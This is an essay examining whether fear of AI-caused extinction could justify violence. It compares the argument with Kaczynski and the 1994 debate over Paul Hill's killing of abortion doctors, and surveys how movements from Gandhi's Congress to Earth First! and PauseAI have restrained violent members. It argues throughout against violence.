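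Theodore Kaczynski, an American mathematician who killed three people and injured many more between 1978 and 1995, was certain in this way. In *Industrial Society and Its Future*, which The Washington Post published in 1995, he argued that industrial technology was destroying human freedom and dignity, and that if the system survived it would permanently reduce people to "engineered products". He thought reform was hopeless, because each new technology seems worth having on its own even though together they leave people less free. He expected the collapse of industrial society to cause great suffering, but he believed a later collapse would be worse, so he wanted a revolution to bring the system down soon. He wrote that he had killed people to get this message before the public.

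Much of Kaczynski's reasoning resembles the argument from catastrophe. He believed that humanity faced a permanent loss, that peaceful methods could not prevent it and that delay would make things worse. Some of his worries about technology were reasonable, and many peaceful people share them. But even if he was right about the danger, he had no good reason to think that killing people would lead to a revolution. The killings got his essay into a national newspaper, but industrial society has kept growing in the three decades since.

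A believer in AI risk could rightly object that his evidence is much better than Kaczynski's, since many experts take the danger seriously. A rule allowing violence only when many experts believe in the danger would exclude most of the twenty groups. But expert agreement about the danger does not extend to the claim that killing people would reduce it. He could instead propose a rule allowing violence only when people are right about everything, including the effects of the violence. But people can follow that rule only by acting when they think they are right, as Kaczynski did.

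### Humility and complacency

Humility also counts against doing nothing. People who dismiss the danger may be wrong too, and a mistake that led to extinction would be the worst and least reversible of all. They also have self-serving reasons for their view. An AI executive stands to make a fortune if his product is safe, and an ordinary person who decides that protest is pointless doesn't have to give up time for it. If a 5% chance of extinction is a reasonable estimate, it is far too high to ignore.

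This is a strong argument against complacency, but killing is not the only alternative to doing nothing. *Pacing the Frontier*, a staff letter from July 2026, shows one way to act under uncertainty. It asks for the means to slow AI down because society "may need the option to buy time", and it does not claim to know how fast AI will improve. Governments that slow AI can let companies speed up again if the danger turns out to be small, whereas someone who kills a researcher can't undo it after learning that he was wrong.

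Lawful action can also do lasting harm. If a pause delayed a cure for cancer by five years, the resulting deaths would be as irreversible as the murder of a researcher. Governments can be slow to repeal bad laws, but a legislature can hear from the patients and researchers whom a pause would affect, and it can change the terms as it learns more. A lone attacker imposes his decision on people who have had no chance to point out any mistake in his reasoning. This difference would matter less if no lawful options remained, although he would still need good evidence that violence would help.

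Humility alone does not rule out all force. If a man is shooting into a crowd, a bystander can see that he is dangerous and that stopping him will save people. Nearly anyone else there would reach the same conclusion, so she has no reason to suspect that she is the one person in a thousand who has misjudged the situation. She may still be wrong, but the small chance of a mistake does not justify letting him go on shooting.

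## A test case: the killing of abortion doctors and the debate that followed

Paul Hill, a former Presbyterian minister in Florida, believed that abortion doctors were murdering children and that other people could use force to stop them, just as a bystander could stop a man shooting into a crowd. Most of the American anti-abortion movement agreed that abortion was murder but rejected his conclusion that force was justified, so its members had to explain why. Their debate is the closest historical parallel to the argument from catastrophe, and it is instructive whoever is right about abortion.

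### Hill's principle

In March 1993, Michael Griffin killed a doctor, David Gunn, outside a clinic in Pensacola, Florida. According to Christianity Today's *Florida Shootings Stifle Pro-lifers*, Hill phoned a television talk show two days later and soon appeared on it. He then formed a group called Defensive Action, which campaigned for Griffin's acquittal. In a signed statement reproduced in the Southern Poverty Law Center's *The Signers*, Hill and 33 others called the killing justifiable if Griffin had meant to defend unborn children. On 29 July 1994, Hill killed another Pensacola doctor, John Britton, and Britton's escort, James Barrett. A Florida court sentenced Hill to death that December.

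Hill based his case on the principle that "whatever force is legitimate in defending a born child" is also "legitimate in defending an unborn child". This leaves open how much force is legitimate in defending a born child, so an opponent of abortion can accept the principle and still condemn Hill, as long as they would also condemn a similar killing meant to save schoolchildren. Replies to Hill can be tested by imagining schoolchildren in place of fetuses. If a reply would then sound absurd, the person giving it has probably stopped treating a fetus as a child.

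Some observers doubted that any reply to Hill's argument could succeed. Time's *Why Not Kill the Baby Killers?* suggested that Hill's logic, though perhaps insane, was more consistent than that of people who shared his premises but rejected his conclusion. Christianity Today welcomed most abortion opponents' instinctive rejection of the killings but warned that they needed reasons too.

In December 1994, the magazine First Things published "Killing Abortionists", a symposium in which 17 opponents of abortion, including Alvare and Arkes, responded to Hill's principle. Most relied on conditions from just war ethics, and several used more than one.

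### Authority

The most common reply was that Hill had no authority to kill. Terry Schlossberg, who led a Presbyterian anti-abortion group, quoted John Calvin's view that the most savage tyrant is better than no government. Jean Garton of Lutherans for Life wrote that citizens may protest the law and try to change it, but may not become "justice vigilantes". George Weigel, a Catholic writer, thought that private killing would destroy democracy, and that legal abortion threatened to do the same. Cardinal John O'Connor, the archbishop of New York, pointed out that a clinic guard could then use lethal force against the attacker, and asked where the spiral would end.

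Ronald Sider and Keith Pavlischek, two evangelical writers, answered the objection that revolutionaries never have official permission. Calvin allowed resistance to a tyrant if lesser officials led it, and Sider and Pavlischek thought a modern rebel would at least need the backing of a broad community. Hill lacked even the backing of his church, which had expelled him.

Earle Fox, a clergyman, attacked this kind of reply in a letter in First Things' *On Killing Abortionists* (March 1995). If a gunman were on his way to murder the children in a school, Fox wrote, all the parents in town would surround the school with whatever weapons they could find. He was right that they would not need anyone's permission. So the reply fails in this case if it means that private people may never use deadly force to save a child.

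Francis Canavan, a Jesuit political scientist, made a better version of this argument. He said that a legal system that tolerated Hill's killings would also leave animal rights activists, environmentalists and people fed up with environmentalists free to kill. The parents in Fox's example all agree that the gunman is a murderer, whereas Americans disagree deeply about whether abortion is murder. A society that lets each side kill over such a question will soon be at war with itself. Someone who believes that abortion kills children can still accept this argument. But it is mainly a reason for the law to punish people like Hill, and Hill could reply that a just act may still be illegal.

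### Last resort

Several contributors said that Hill had other options. Richard Land, who headed the Southern Baptist Convention's Christian Life Commission, wrote that violent resistance could be justified only if a government had lost all legitimacy and closed off protest and reform. His commission had met that September to draft a longer statement, "The Struggle Against Abortion: Why the Use of Lethal Force is Not Morally Justifiable", also known as the Nashville Declaration of Conscience. Land thought abortion opponents had to be able to defend, not just state, their view that killing doctors was wrong when they faced people who shared their premise.

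Bernard Nathanson, a doctor who had once run a large abortion clinic, thought lethal force could be right if someone caught a doctor beginning an abortion and had no other way to stop it. But he thought Hill had acted as a "dispenser of justice" when the courts, the legislatures and street protest were still open to him. Nathanson contrasted him with John Brown, who tried to start a slave revolt in 1859 and believed that every legitimate means of protest was closed. Land disagreed about Brown because he thought no individual had the right to commit such violence. Both men thought Hill still had lawful options, but they disagreed about whether violence could have been justified if he had none.

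Eric Voellm, another of the First Things letter writers, replied that for "that child, that morning" every other means was exhausted. This objection is powerful because nobody would advise a bystander outside the school to write to Congress while the gunman walked in. People who treat the availability of elections as a complete answer to Hill are thinking of abortion as an unjust policy rather than as the killing of children today.

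Ann Scheidler of the Pro-Life Action League took the premise more seriously. She argued that shooting a doctor is not the least force that would work, because many other tactics could keep him from performing abortions. By the same rule, a bystander at the school would have to lock the door instead of shooting if that would keep the gunman out. She also argued that nobody can be certain a doctor arriving at a clinic will perform abortions, since some have arrived only to clear their desks and quit. But hardly anyone would demand that much certainty before stopping the gunman.

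### Whether killing would save anyone

Frederica Mathewes-Green, who spoke for a coalition of women's anti-abortion groups, argued that killing doctors was futile because a woman who wanted an abortion would take her money to someone else, and "there will always be a taker". She concluded that the only way to save the children was to help their mothers, and that people who wanted to make empty gestures should choose "those that don't involve killing someone". Canavan agreed that such attacks saved very few lives, and thought they made it much harder to persuade the public. The journalist Nat Hentoff believed the attacks had led the state to give clinics more support, which increased the number of abortions. Ralph Reed of the Christian Coalition wrote that the killers had done more damage to the cause than many supporters of abortion had.

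This reply does not weaken the premise. If a child's guardians were determined to have the child killed and could hire another killer tomorrow, shooting the first killer would not save the child.

However, it depends on facts that people disputed at the time. The Los Angeles Times' *Abortion Foes Test the Limits* (1993) found people on both sides who believed that the violence was working. A clinic in Baton Rouge, for example, had closed because it could not replace a doctor who had retired. Jacobson and Royer's later study of clinic attacks mostly supports Mathewes-Green. But it did find extra births, which someone with Hill's beliefs would have to weigh against the people the attackers killed and the harm to the cause.

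Richard Stith, a law professor, raised a different objection in his letter to First Things. He thought Hill was wrong because the killing would probably only delay abortions. But he noted that the law lets people use lethal force to protect someone who is already dying, even if this gains the person only a few days, so a delay can have value. Stith called Hill "a brave and good man", which shows how little blame some people attach to violence when their only objection is that it doesn't work.

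Another reader, Ernest Fraser, applied the success condition to one of Nathanson's examples, the killing of the Nazi official Reinhard Heydrich by two Czechoslovak agents in 1942. Fraser wrote that Heydrich was "easily replaceable" and that his death did not interfere with the mass killing of Jews. He thought the justification, if there was one, was that Czechoslovakia's government-in-exile was fighting a just war. Even a man as guilty as Heydrich could be a poor target for someone whose only purpose was to stop the Holocaust.

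### Doing evil for a good end

The remaining respondents argued that Hill's method was wrong in itself. Helen Alvare, an official of the Catholic bishops' conference, wrote that Christians may defend another person's life but "may not intend to kill". O'Connor and Scheidler agreed, and O'Connor cited the biblical principle that people must not do evil so that good may come.

Some contributors expressed the idea more loosely. Reed called it hypocrisy to kill in the name of defending life, and Hentoff said that killing an abortion doctor made the killer his "mirror image". These remarks are too broad, because they would also apply to a police officer who shoots the gunman at the school. Hentoff admitted that he would use force to defend his own children and that this would be inconsistent. Cardinal Roger Mahony of Los Angeles said that ends and means must both be good, but accepted that force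 might be legitimate as a last resort.

Rice and Tuskey (1995), in *The Legality and Morality of Using Deadly Force to Protect Unborn Children*, worked out the rule about intention in more detail. They fully accepted Hill's premise and did not regard abortion doctors as innocent. They relied on the Catholic doctrine of double effect, which sometimes permits a person to cause a death that he foresees but does not intend. If a doctor's assistant has a change of heart just as an abortion begins, he may use force against the doctor, provided he intends only to stop him. Shooting the doctor in the car park is different, because the doctor is not yet using force against anyone and the shooter intends his death as a means of preventing abortions. Rice and Tuskey asked why, if this were permissible, it would not also be permissible to kill the doctor on the golf course.

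They allowed intentional killing only in a just war, a lawful execution or a justified rebellion. A rebellion must meet five conditions:

1. The government is violating fundamental rights in a certain, grave and prolonged way.
2. All other means of redress have been exhausted.
3. The rebellion will not cause worse disorder.
4. It has a well-founded hope of success.
5. Nobody can reasonably foresee a better solution.

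Rice and Tuskey thought that legal abortion was a grave violation of rights, but that its opponents had not exhausted other means and had little hope of winning a rebellion. They added that in a democracy, a movement with enough support to win a rebellion would probably have enough to change the law. This is a good argument, although a well-armed minority can sometimes win a war after losing an election.

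The rule against intending to kill passes the schoolchildren test in one sense, since Rice and Tuskey would apply it to born children too. But it would also forbid a bystander to shoot the gunman as he walks towards the school, because he is not yet using force either. Most people would allow the shooting if there were no other way to stop him. Readers who hold the rule on religious authority may accept that result, but the rule will not persuade many others.

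Rice and Tuskey also argued, without relying on doctrine, that a doctor may change his mind. If someone had killed Nathanson in the early 1970s, the movement would have lost one of its best advocates.

### Contributors who avoided the question

Hadley Arkes, a political theorist at Amherst College, came closest to agreeing with Hill. He thought the answer was "jarringly plain" to anyone who took the premise seriously, and that Hill's act was not on the same moral plane as the doctor's. But he opposed endorsing it because the public would see only a lawless killing and others might copy it. Arkes respects the premise, but he explains why people should not praise Hill rather than why Hill should not have killed.

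Robert George, a Princeton philosopher, wrote a parody in which he declared himself "personally opposed to killing abortionists" but unwilling to impose his view on others, and concluded that he was "moderately pro-choice". He was mocking politicians who talk about abortion this way, and the parody gives no reason to think that Hill was wrong.

First Things printed nine letters about the symposium, and only Fox's clearly defended Hill. Kelly (2017) exaggerates in *No Resort to Violence* by writing that most of the letters criticised the contributors for failing to defend justified violence. Voellm wondered whether his own arguments for restraint were excuses for cowardice. Tom Sheahen thought Hill won "on the level of logic alone" and complained that nobody had said how to protect a particular child on a particular day. Yet he admired a leader of the protest group Operation Rescue who said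 he would have stepped in front of the gun. Robert White, who did not share the magazine's view of abortion, told the contributors that they could not condemn Hill because he was "an extension of themselves".

Mathewes-Green had in fact answered Sheahen's question. Someone who wants to save a particular child that day should talk to the mother.

### What the movement did

Before Hill killed anyone, the elders of his church told him to stop writing in defence of "justifiable homicide", and they expelled him in 1993 when he ignored them. Christianity Today reports that leaders of anti-abortion groups also tried to change his mind at a meeting in Chicago in April 1994. On the day of the killings, 14 groups held a joint press conference to condemn them. The American Center for Law and Justice, which was representing Hill in a free-speech case, dropped him the same day. Time found this suspicious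 because Hill had never hidden his views, but lawyers can defend a man's right to speak without agreeing with him.

The National Right to Life Committee, the largest anti-abortion organisation, had already taken a firmer position than most of the symposium. When the Los Angeles Times asked in 1993 whether the violence was effective, the committee's spokeswoman answered, "It wouldn't matter if it was effective, we would reject it anyway." Unlike an argument from futility, her position did not depend on the violence being ineffective, but she gave no reason for it.

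Other groups refused to condemn Hill. Advocates for Life Ministries in Oregon said that the killing of Barrett was wrong but would not judge the killing of Britton. Joseph Foreman, who had helped found Operation Rescue and had signed Hill's statement, raised the consistency challenge with his own side, arguing that anyone who would not defend a fetus as they would their family had accepted that the fetus was not quite human. Some signers of the statement later withdrew their names.

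The killings also led some leaders to reconsider peaceful protest. On 30 December 1994, a gunman killed two people at clinics in Brookline, near Boston. The Christian Science Monitor's *Killings Spur Move to Stem Abortion Clinic Violence* (1995) reports that Cardinal Bernard Law, the archbishop of Boston, asked Catholics to stop gathering outside clinics, even to pray, and cancelled a vigil planned for New Year's Eve. In *Cardinal Law's Statement Asking For A Moratorium on Pro-Life Demonstrations* (1995), he promised times of prayer in churches instead. Some activists derided the request, but a spokesman for Operation Rescue conceded that controversial protests had probably stopped working. The Fall River Diocesan Newspaper's *Sorrow dominates Church reactions to clinic murders* (1995) reports that Catholic and anti-abortion leaders debated whether to extend the pause nationwide.

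A pause was a real sacrifice for people who believed that their presence outside clinics saved lives. In *Cardinal O'Connor's Response to Violence at Abortion Clinics*, O'Connor defended Law's request as a response to local conditions and told anyone with an urge to kill an abortion doctor to "kill me instead". Leaders from both sides of the abortion debate in Boston also began to meet in secret, and had done so for nearly six years when Fowler, Gamble and colleagues (2001) revealed the talks in the Boston Globe.

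Kelly describes similar condemnations after later attacks, including the murder of the doctor George Tiller in 2009. Spokespeople for the movement usually called the killers "lone wolves" with no connection to any anti-abortion organisation. That may have been true of the killers. But in 1993 the sociologist Dallas Blanchard told the Los Angeles Times that about half the people caught for violence against clinics and their staff were longtime activists frustrated with other methods.

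### How far the parallel extends to existential risk

If Hill was right about abortion, his case for violence was stronger than the case for attacking an AI researcher. He could point to particular victims who would almost certainly die that day, and to a doctor who would kill them deliberately and in person. An AI researcher adds to an uncertain risk to everyone, usually without meaning to hurt anyone. On Hill's view, each prevented abortion also saved a child, whereas small setbacks to AI research don't each save someone. So people who think Hill acted wrongly even on his own premises have more reason to oppose violence against AI researchers. This argument won't persuade readers who agree with Fox.

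Some replies to Hill work less well against someone who fears extinction. Mathewes-Green pointed out that Hill was not defending his own child, but a person who expects AI to kill everyone is trying to protect his own children as well as strangers. A bigger difference is time, because someone who expects a catastrophe within five years cannot wait as long as abortion opponents did. Their lawful route took 49 years, from *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that made abortion a constitutional right, until the Supreme Court overturned it in 2022.

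On the other hand, he may have a better chance of persuading people quickly. Americans disagree about abortion largely because they disagree about the moral status of a fetus, and new evidence rarely settles that question. Nearly everyone agrees that human extinction would be terrible, and most of the dispute about AI is over whether extinction will happen. A serious accident or a convincing experiment could change many people's minds in a few months, including the researchers' own.

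## How earlier movements dealt with their violent members

Cardinal Law asked Catholics to give up their peaceful gatherings outside abortion clinics because someone else had been violent. Leaders of other movements have made similar decisions, and some have also suspended colleagues, given up tactics or helped the police. Several of these leaders plainly believed in their cause and still made large sacrifices to keep it peaceful, which counts against Klinghoffer's suspicion that people who refuse to use violence don't wholly believe in their cause.

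### Stopping a campaign

By early 1922, Mohandas Gandhi had spent more than a year leading a campaign of non-cooperation with British rule in India. The Indian National Congress, the main independence party, was about to begin mass civil disobedience in Bardoli, in western India, where farmers would refuse to pay their taxes. Gandhi notified the Viceroy of this on 1 February. Three days later, at Chauri Chaura in northern India, police fired on protesters, ran out of ammunition and retreated into their station. The crowd set fire to the building and killed more than 20 policemen.

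According to *The Collected Works of Mahatma Gandhi* (1966), Gandhi then asked the campaign's workers at Bardoli what to do. All but three wanted to go ahead, because they thought retreating straight after a challenge to the Viceroy would disgrace the country. Gandhi stopped the campaign anyway, and on 12 February the party's Working Committee suspended mass civil disobedience indefinitely. It told farmers to pay their taxes, ended most picketing, and ordered local committees to remove any volunteer who did not keep the pledge of nonviolence. Gandhi fasted for five days and urged the killers to give themselves up.

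Gandhi's reasons were partly religious and partly practical. He asked who would control people willing to do such things if the campaign succeeded and the British gave up power. He had already rejected the idea that violent and nonviolent methods could help each other, writing that two opposite forces "cannot both go in the same direction".

He lost a great deal of support because of the decision. He described "a hurricane of opposition" at the party's next national meeting, though the meeting approved the suspension. The government arrested him in March. SabrangIndia's *Bhagat Singh and the Assembly Bombing of 1929* reports that Congress then divided, and that some leaders formed a party to contest elections while younger members founded an armed group, the Hindustan Republican Association.

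Stopping the campaign may therefore have removed a restraint on people willing to use violence. The *History of the Indian Revolutionary Movement* supports this, describing how revolutionaries postponed their activities out of deference to Gandhi until Chauri Chaura. But *Bengal Terrorism And Marxist Left* links outbreaks of terrorism in Bengal to periods of mass agitation, including the non-cooperation campaign itself. If that is right, continuing the campaign might also have led to more violence.

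Another drawback of stopping after any violence is that one mob can end a national campaign. Gandhi seems to have become less willing to accept this. He began a new campaign of civil disobedience in 1930 and did not call it off when revolutionaries raided armouries in Chittagong that April.

### Suspending a leader

When an officer calls for violence, an organisation can act before anyone commits it. In May 1959, a jury in Monroe, North Carolina, acquitted a white man of trying to rape a Black woman. Robert F. Williams, the leader of the local branch of the NAACP, a national civil rights organisation, responded by calling for Black people to stop "lynchings with lynchings". Roy Wilkins, the NAACP's executive secretary, spoke to him the next morning and suspended him after he confirmed the words. In June, after a hearing, the board upheld the suspension and set it at six months. Delegates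 to the annual convention backed it by 764 votes to 14, according to a programme in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting.

The NAACP accepted violence in self-defense. In *The Single Issue in the Robert Williams Case* (1959), it pointed out that since its founding it had defended Black people who killed to protect their lives and homes. In 1925, for example, it hired Clarence Darrow to represent Ossian Sweet, a Detroit doctor on trial for murder after someone shot a member of a white mob outside his house. But a lynching is planned in advance, so it is never defensive. Just war ethics similarly distinguishes stopping an attacker from punishing someone for an earlier wrong.

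Williams said he had been speaking only for himself. The NAACP replied that an officer could hardly speak publicly on such a subject as a private citizen, and that segregationists could use his words to claim that the organization supported mob violence. This is a sensible reason to hold officers to a stricter standard than ordinary members.

The suspension protected the NAACP's name better than it restrained Williams. He kept leading the Monroe branch until 1961, then left the country and made radio broadcasts from Cuba calling on Black Americans to rise up. His 1962 book, *Negroes with Guns*, influenced Huey Newton, who co-founded the Black Panther Party. The American Archive of Public Broadcasting programme concluded that the NAACP had punished Williams for saying aloud what many Black Americans, including some of its own board members, felt. If so, the overwhelming vote may have reflected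 concern for the organisation's reputation as much as moral disapproval. That concern was still a good reason to suspend him, since the NAACP depended on courts and legislatures.

### Pledges and training

Before their 1963 marches against segregation in Birmingham, Alabama, the organisers tried to prevent violence by asking each volunteer to sign a commitment card. Claremont McKenna College reproduces the card's text from Martin Luther King's *Why We Can't Wait*. Signers pledged their "person and body" to the nonviolent movement and accepted ten rules, which included remembering that the movement sought "justice and reconciliation", not victory, and being courteous to both friends and opponents.

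Bhamwiki's *Nonviolence pledge* shows that the card also listed other work, such as cooking, typing and driving. People who could not promise to take a blow without hitting back could still help in these ways. King wrote that the organisers rehearsed confrontations with volunteers and did not let everyone march. They also held mass meetings every night, where they could repeat the rules to people about to face the police.

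The police used dogs and fire hoses on the marchers, most of whom kept their pledge. Onlookers had made no such pledge, and when some of them began throwing things at the police, James Bevel, one of the organisers, borrowed a police loudspeaker and told the crowd to be nonviolent or leave. In May the two sides reached an agreement that met many of the protesters' demands. A riot broke out later that month after segregationists bombed the home of King's brother and a motel that the movement used. Teaching American History's *Birmingham Manifesto* notes that the bombing of a Black church killed four girls that September. Nonviolence did not protect the movement from attack, but it made it very hard to blame both sides equally.

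Volunteers in both India and Birmingham signed pledges of nonviolence, but a signature alone did not guarantee that they would keep to it. Several leaders of the crowd at Chauri Chaura were volunteers. Gandhi admitted that local committees had enrolled people carelessly, and that some had joined without intending to remain nonviolent. The organisers in Birmingham had a much smaller group to manage and met volunteers in person before deciding who should march.

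### Renouncing a tactic

Sometimes the danger comes from a tactic that a movement has promoted as an attack on property. Members of Earth First!, an American environmental network, had long advocated tree spiking, which means driving metal spikes into trees to make them hazardous to saw. On 8 May 1987, a saw at a mill in Cloverdale, California, hit a spike and broke. Part of the blade struck George Alexander, a 23-year-old worker, breaking his jaw in five places and cutting his jugular vein. He survived because a friend held the vein together until the ambulance came.

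Nobody ever established who had spiked the tree. Judi Bari, an activist who later interviewed Alexander, argues in *The Secret History of Tree Spiking* (1993) that Earth First! was almost certainly not responsible. She did not think this excused the network, because people who advocate a tactic should "take responsibility for its results". Dave Foreman, one of its founders, had first responded by saying that he was sorry somebody had been hurt but was more concerned about old forests, owls and salmon. Bari thought such remarks made it harder for the public to believe that Earth First! was not involved.

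Some members had second thoughts within weeks. In *If Somebody Kills Themselves, Just Blame it on Earth First!*, Ongerth quotes Darryl Cherney, an organiser in northern California, saying in June 1987 that anyone who had advocated spiking had to "rethink their position". But the local groups renounced spiking only in April 1990, after Gene Lawhorn, an Oregon mill worker, challenged activists at a conference to do so publicly. He told them that spiking endangered workers and gave the timber companies useful propaganda. In its statement, Northern California Earth First! (1990) described loggers and mill workers as neighbours who ought to be allies. It also admitted that nobody could speak for the whole network, because Earth First! was not a membership organisation.

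Cherney added large qualifications. He and his colleagues would ask people not to spike trees in future, but they would not condemn most of those who did, and they would keep selling a sabotage manual with a disclaimer. The decision was also "not irrevocable, should the forest situation worsen". That last condition is a serious weakness, because the people most likely to resort to dangerous tactics already think the situation is desperate. A promise with a similar condition would not restrain someone who expects extinction.

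Even this limited renunciation divided the network. The Los Angeles Times' *She May Be Broken, but She Remains Unbowed* reports that Foreman broke with the northern Californians over the renunciation and their nonviolence pledge, and left Earth First! soon after. The Earth First! Journal (1990) devoted several pages of its September issue to resignations, followed by articles for and against spiking. *The Secret History of Tree Spiking, Part 3* (That Green Union Guy, 2015), written by a supporter of Bari's, says that no groups outside northern California and southern Oregon ever joined the renunciation, although most stopped spiking after 1990. The renunciation may not have been the reason, since Congress had made tree spiking on federal land a crime in 1988.

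The groups had defended sabotage for years, and one press conference did not quickly repair their reputation with allies or the authorities either. They were planning peaceful protests against logging that summer, but the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that the Sierra Club and several other mainstream organisations had withdrawn their support as tension with loggers grew. On 24 May, six weeks after the renunciation, a bomb exploded in Bari's car and badly injured her. The police arrested her and Cherney on suspicion of transporting it, though prosecutors never charged them.

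### Public separation

Leaders can't suspend people who belong to a different organisation. In Britain, the National Union of Women's Suffrage Societies (NUWSS), led by Millicent Fawcett, campaigned lawfully for votes for women. Emmeline Pankhurst and her daughters ran the Women's Social and Political Union (WSPU), whose members began by heckling politicians and later smashed windows, burned buildings and planted bombs. Fawcett was friendly to the WSPU at first, and in 1906 held a banquet for members who had just left prison. By 1909, after the militants had begun to use force, the NUWSS had formally condemned violence as a political method.

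It also tried to show the public that it was different from the militants. In the summer of 1913, its members walked to London from many parts of the country, presenting themselves as law-abiding suffragists. Some crowds mistook them for militants and attacked them, so members of the larger and more peaceful organisation suffered for what the smaller one had done.

It is hard to say how much the militants harmed the cause. In March 1912 they smashed windows across the West End of London, and later that month a bill to give some women the vote failed in the House of Commons by 14 votes. Some MPs blamed the window-breaking, but Irish nationalists also voted against the bill, mainly because they feared it would delay self-government for Ireland. The WSPU stopped its attacks when war broke out in 1914, and many women over 30 gained the vote in 1918. Supporters of the militants can argue that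 politicians feared the attacks would resume after the war, though supporters of Fawcett can reply that Parliament acted only after the attacks had stopped.

### Helping the police

In August 2008, someone set fire to the home of a scientist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, while the scientist's family was inside. They escaped from an upstairs window, and the police suspected animal rights extremists. The Los Angeles Times' *Officials decry attacks on UC staff* reported that officials offered a $30,000 reward for information. The Humane Society of the United States, a large animal welfare charity, contributed $2,500. The reward soon grew, and UC Santa Cruz (2008) listed the charity's donation alongside $20,000 from the FBI and $15,000 from the university.

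The Humane Society's share of the reward was too small to make much difference to the investigation, and the police do not appear to have caught the attackers. But contributing showed its opposition more clearly than a statement of regret, because someone who secretly welcomed the attack would probably not pay for information about who did it. It also left investigation and punishment to the authorities. Gandhi had done something similar when he asked Congress workers near Chauri Chaura to find the killers and urge them to surrender. Such cooperation can frighten peaceful activists who distrust the police, so it is easier for an established charity than for a group whose members have often gone to jail for protesting.

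| Movement | Measure | Trigger | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian National Congress, 1922 | Stopped civil disobedience | Killing of policemen at Chauri Chaura | Congress divided; some members took up arms |
| NAACP, 1959 | Suspended a branch president | Call to answer lynching with lynching | Convention agreed; Williams kept his views |
| Birmingham campaign, 1963 | Pledge and training | None; it was a precaution | Most marchers stayed peaceful; some onlookers did not |
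| Northern California Earth First!, 1990 | Renounced tree spiking | Injury of a mill worker in 1987 and pressure from workers | Few other groups followed; a founder left |
| NUWSS, from about 1909 | Condemned the militants | Growing violence by the WSPU | The public often confused the two |
| Humane Society, 2008 | Contributed to a reward | Fire at a scientist's home | Apparently no arrest for the fire |

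### What gives leaders control

Leaders can discipline people who want something from them. Williams valued his position in the NAACP, and volunteers in Birmingham needed the organisers' approval to march. Earth First! had nothing comparable to withhold, because anyone could use its name without joining. In such a network, control of money and platforms matters more than formal membership. Editors can refuse to publish calls for violence, and donors can refuse to fund a group that tolerates it. Earth First! activists in northern California gave up some of this influence when they renounced tree spiking but kept selling a book that promoted sabotage.

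Reputation can restrain people who have no formal position, but only if they care what the movement thinks of them. Lawhorn persuaded the activists in 1990 partly because they wanted mill workers as allies. Paul Hill, by contrast, killed even after his church expelled him.

Expulsion can even make violence more likely if it cuts someone off from the people who might have talked him out of it, since he may then listen only to those who share his ideas. Members of a violent splinter group can also encourage each other. Gandhi accepted part of this risk when he told Congress members who did not believe in nonviolence to form their own party, because he thought an enemy inside the camp was harder to deal with than one outside. Separation probably does protect a movement's honesty and reputation, but it does less to protect the people the new party might attack, so leaders who expel someone they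 think is dangerous should also warn the police.

A clear rule helps as well. The NAACP could explain why it defended Sweet but suspended Williams, and members who disagreed could say so at a hearing, to the board or at a convention. Cherney's promise to renounce tree spiking without condemning it was less clear, and someone who wanted to go on spiking could have read it as advice about public relations.

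These measures would have little effect on a person who has never joined an organization. He may have read a movement's books and adopted its aims, but he has no position to lose and no colleagues to disappoint. The movement's leaders can only say publicly, before he acts, that they do not want his help.

### The case against condemning allies

Some activists think that movements should never condemn their own side. They argue that condemnation divides people who share a goal, gives opponents a victory and makes moderates look weak. There is good evidence that it causes division. Earth First! lost a founder, and the Indian National Congress was still quarrelling about violence two years after Chauri Chaura. In 1924 a young revolutionary, Gopinath Saha, killed an English businessman whom he had mistaken for Calcutta's police commissioner. The party's Bengal branch praised Saha's patriotism,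 and Live History India's *Gopinath Saha Case* describes how the affair deepened the split between Gandhi's followers and their rivals.

But staying silent about violence can divide a movement too. Mill workers would have stopped working with activists who defended a tactic that could kill them. A movement usually has to disappoint someone, and it has more to gain from the many people violence puts off than from the few who insist on it.

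A sharper complaint, that moderates benefit from radicals they disown, can be true without making the moderates hypocrites. The NUWSS may have looked more reasonable to politicians because the WSPU existed, and experiments on the radical flank effect suggest that this can happen. But a person can benefit from a wrong without wanting it, as a shopkeeper does when someone burns down a rival's shop. He would be a hypocrite only if he condemned the fire while hoping for another. Gandhi accused colleagues of this kind of hypocrisy because they had taken the pledge of nonviolence but did not mind help from people who would break it.

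The complaint also gives moderates no reason to keep quiet, since they benefit only if the public can tell them apart from the radicals.

These cases show what leaders did, but rarely what would have happened otherwise. India became independent 25 years after Gandhi stopped his campaign in 1922, and nobody knows whether continuing it would have brought independence sooner or led to a massacre. Historians also have no way to count the attacks that discipline prevented.

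## How groups campaigning on AI risk have dealt with violence

The campaign against AI risk is much younger than the movements that Gandhi and King led, but its groups have already expelled a co-founder who allegedly beat a colleague and banned a man whom prosecutors accuse of trying to kill Sam Altman. The groups most involved, PauseAI and Stop AI, both want to halt development of the most advanced AI, but they disagree about whether protesters should break the law.

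### PauseAI and Stop AI

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in the Netherlands in May 2023. It organises protests and petitions and lobbies politicians. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that it has grown into an international movement with local chapters, and that Holly Elmore runs a separate American organisation, Pause AI US.

PauseAI counts damage to property as violence and forbids it along with attacks on people. Its volunteers also may not do anything illegal or disruptive, such as trespassing, blocking gates or chaining themselves to doors. Maxime Fournes, its chief executive, has described its protests as people standing in one place and perhaps giving a message, without stopping anyone from getting to work. Elmore told Goldman that PauseAI vets volunteers and tightly controls its messages to avoid any association with extreme views.

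Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who had been involved in PauseAI, found this too timid and wanted civil disobedience. Elmore says she "kicked them out". In 2024 they founded Stop AI, which took ideas from Gene Sharp's *The Methods of Nonviolent Action*, a 1973 book whose methods include sit-ins and deliberately seeking imprisonment. Police arrested Kirchner in February 2025 for blocking doors at an OpenAI office. Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters.

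Two cases, Kirchner's and Reichstadter's, are far too few to show whether people who get used to breaking the law eventually turn to violence. Someone who favours PauseAI's approach might cite what Kirchner allegedly did next as evidence that they do, but Reichstadter's record suggests otherwise. He had practised civil disobedience for years, and in 2022 he climbed a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. In December 2025 he went to jail for allegedly defying a court order to stay away from OpenAI, which is not violence. A simpler reason for PauseAI's rule is that outsiders can easily see whether a protest is legal.

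### The Kirchner case

Kirchner, who was 27, had often promised in public to remain nonviolent, and his friends say they believed him. They also say he could be hot-headed. He thought someone would soon build an AI that would almost certainly kill everyone, and he often talked about the danger to his sister.

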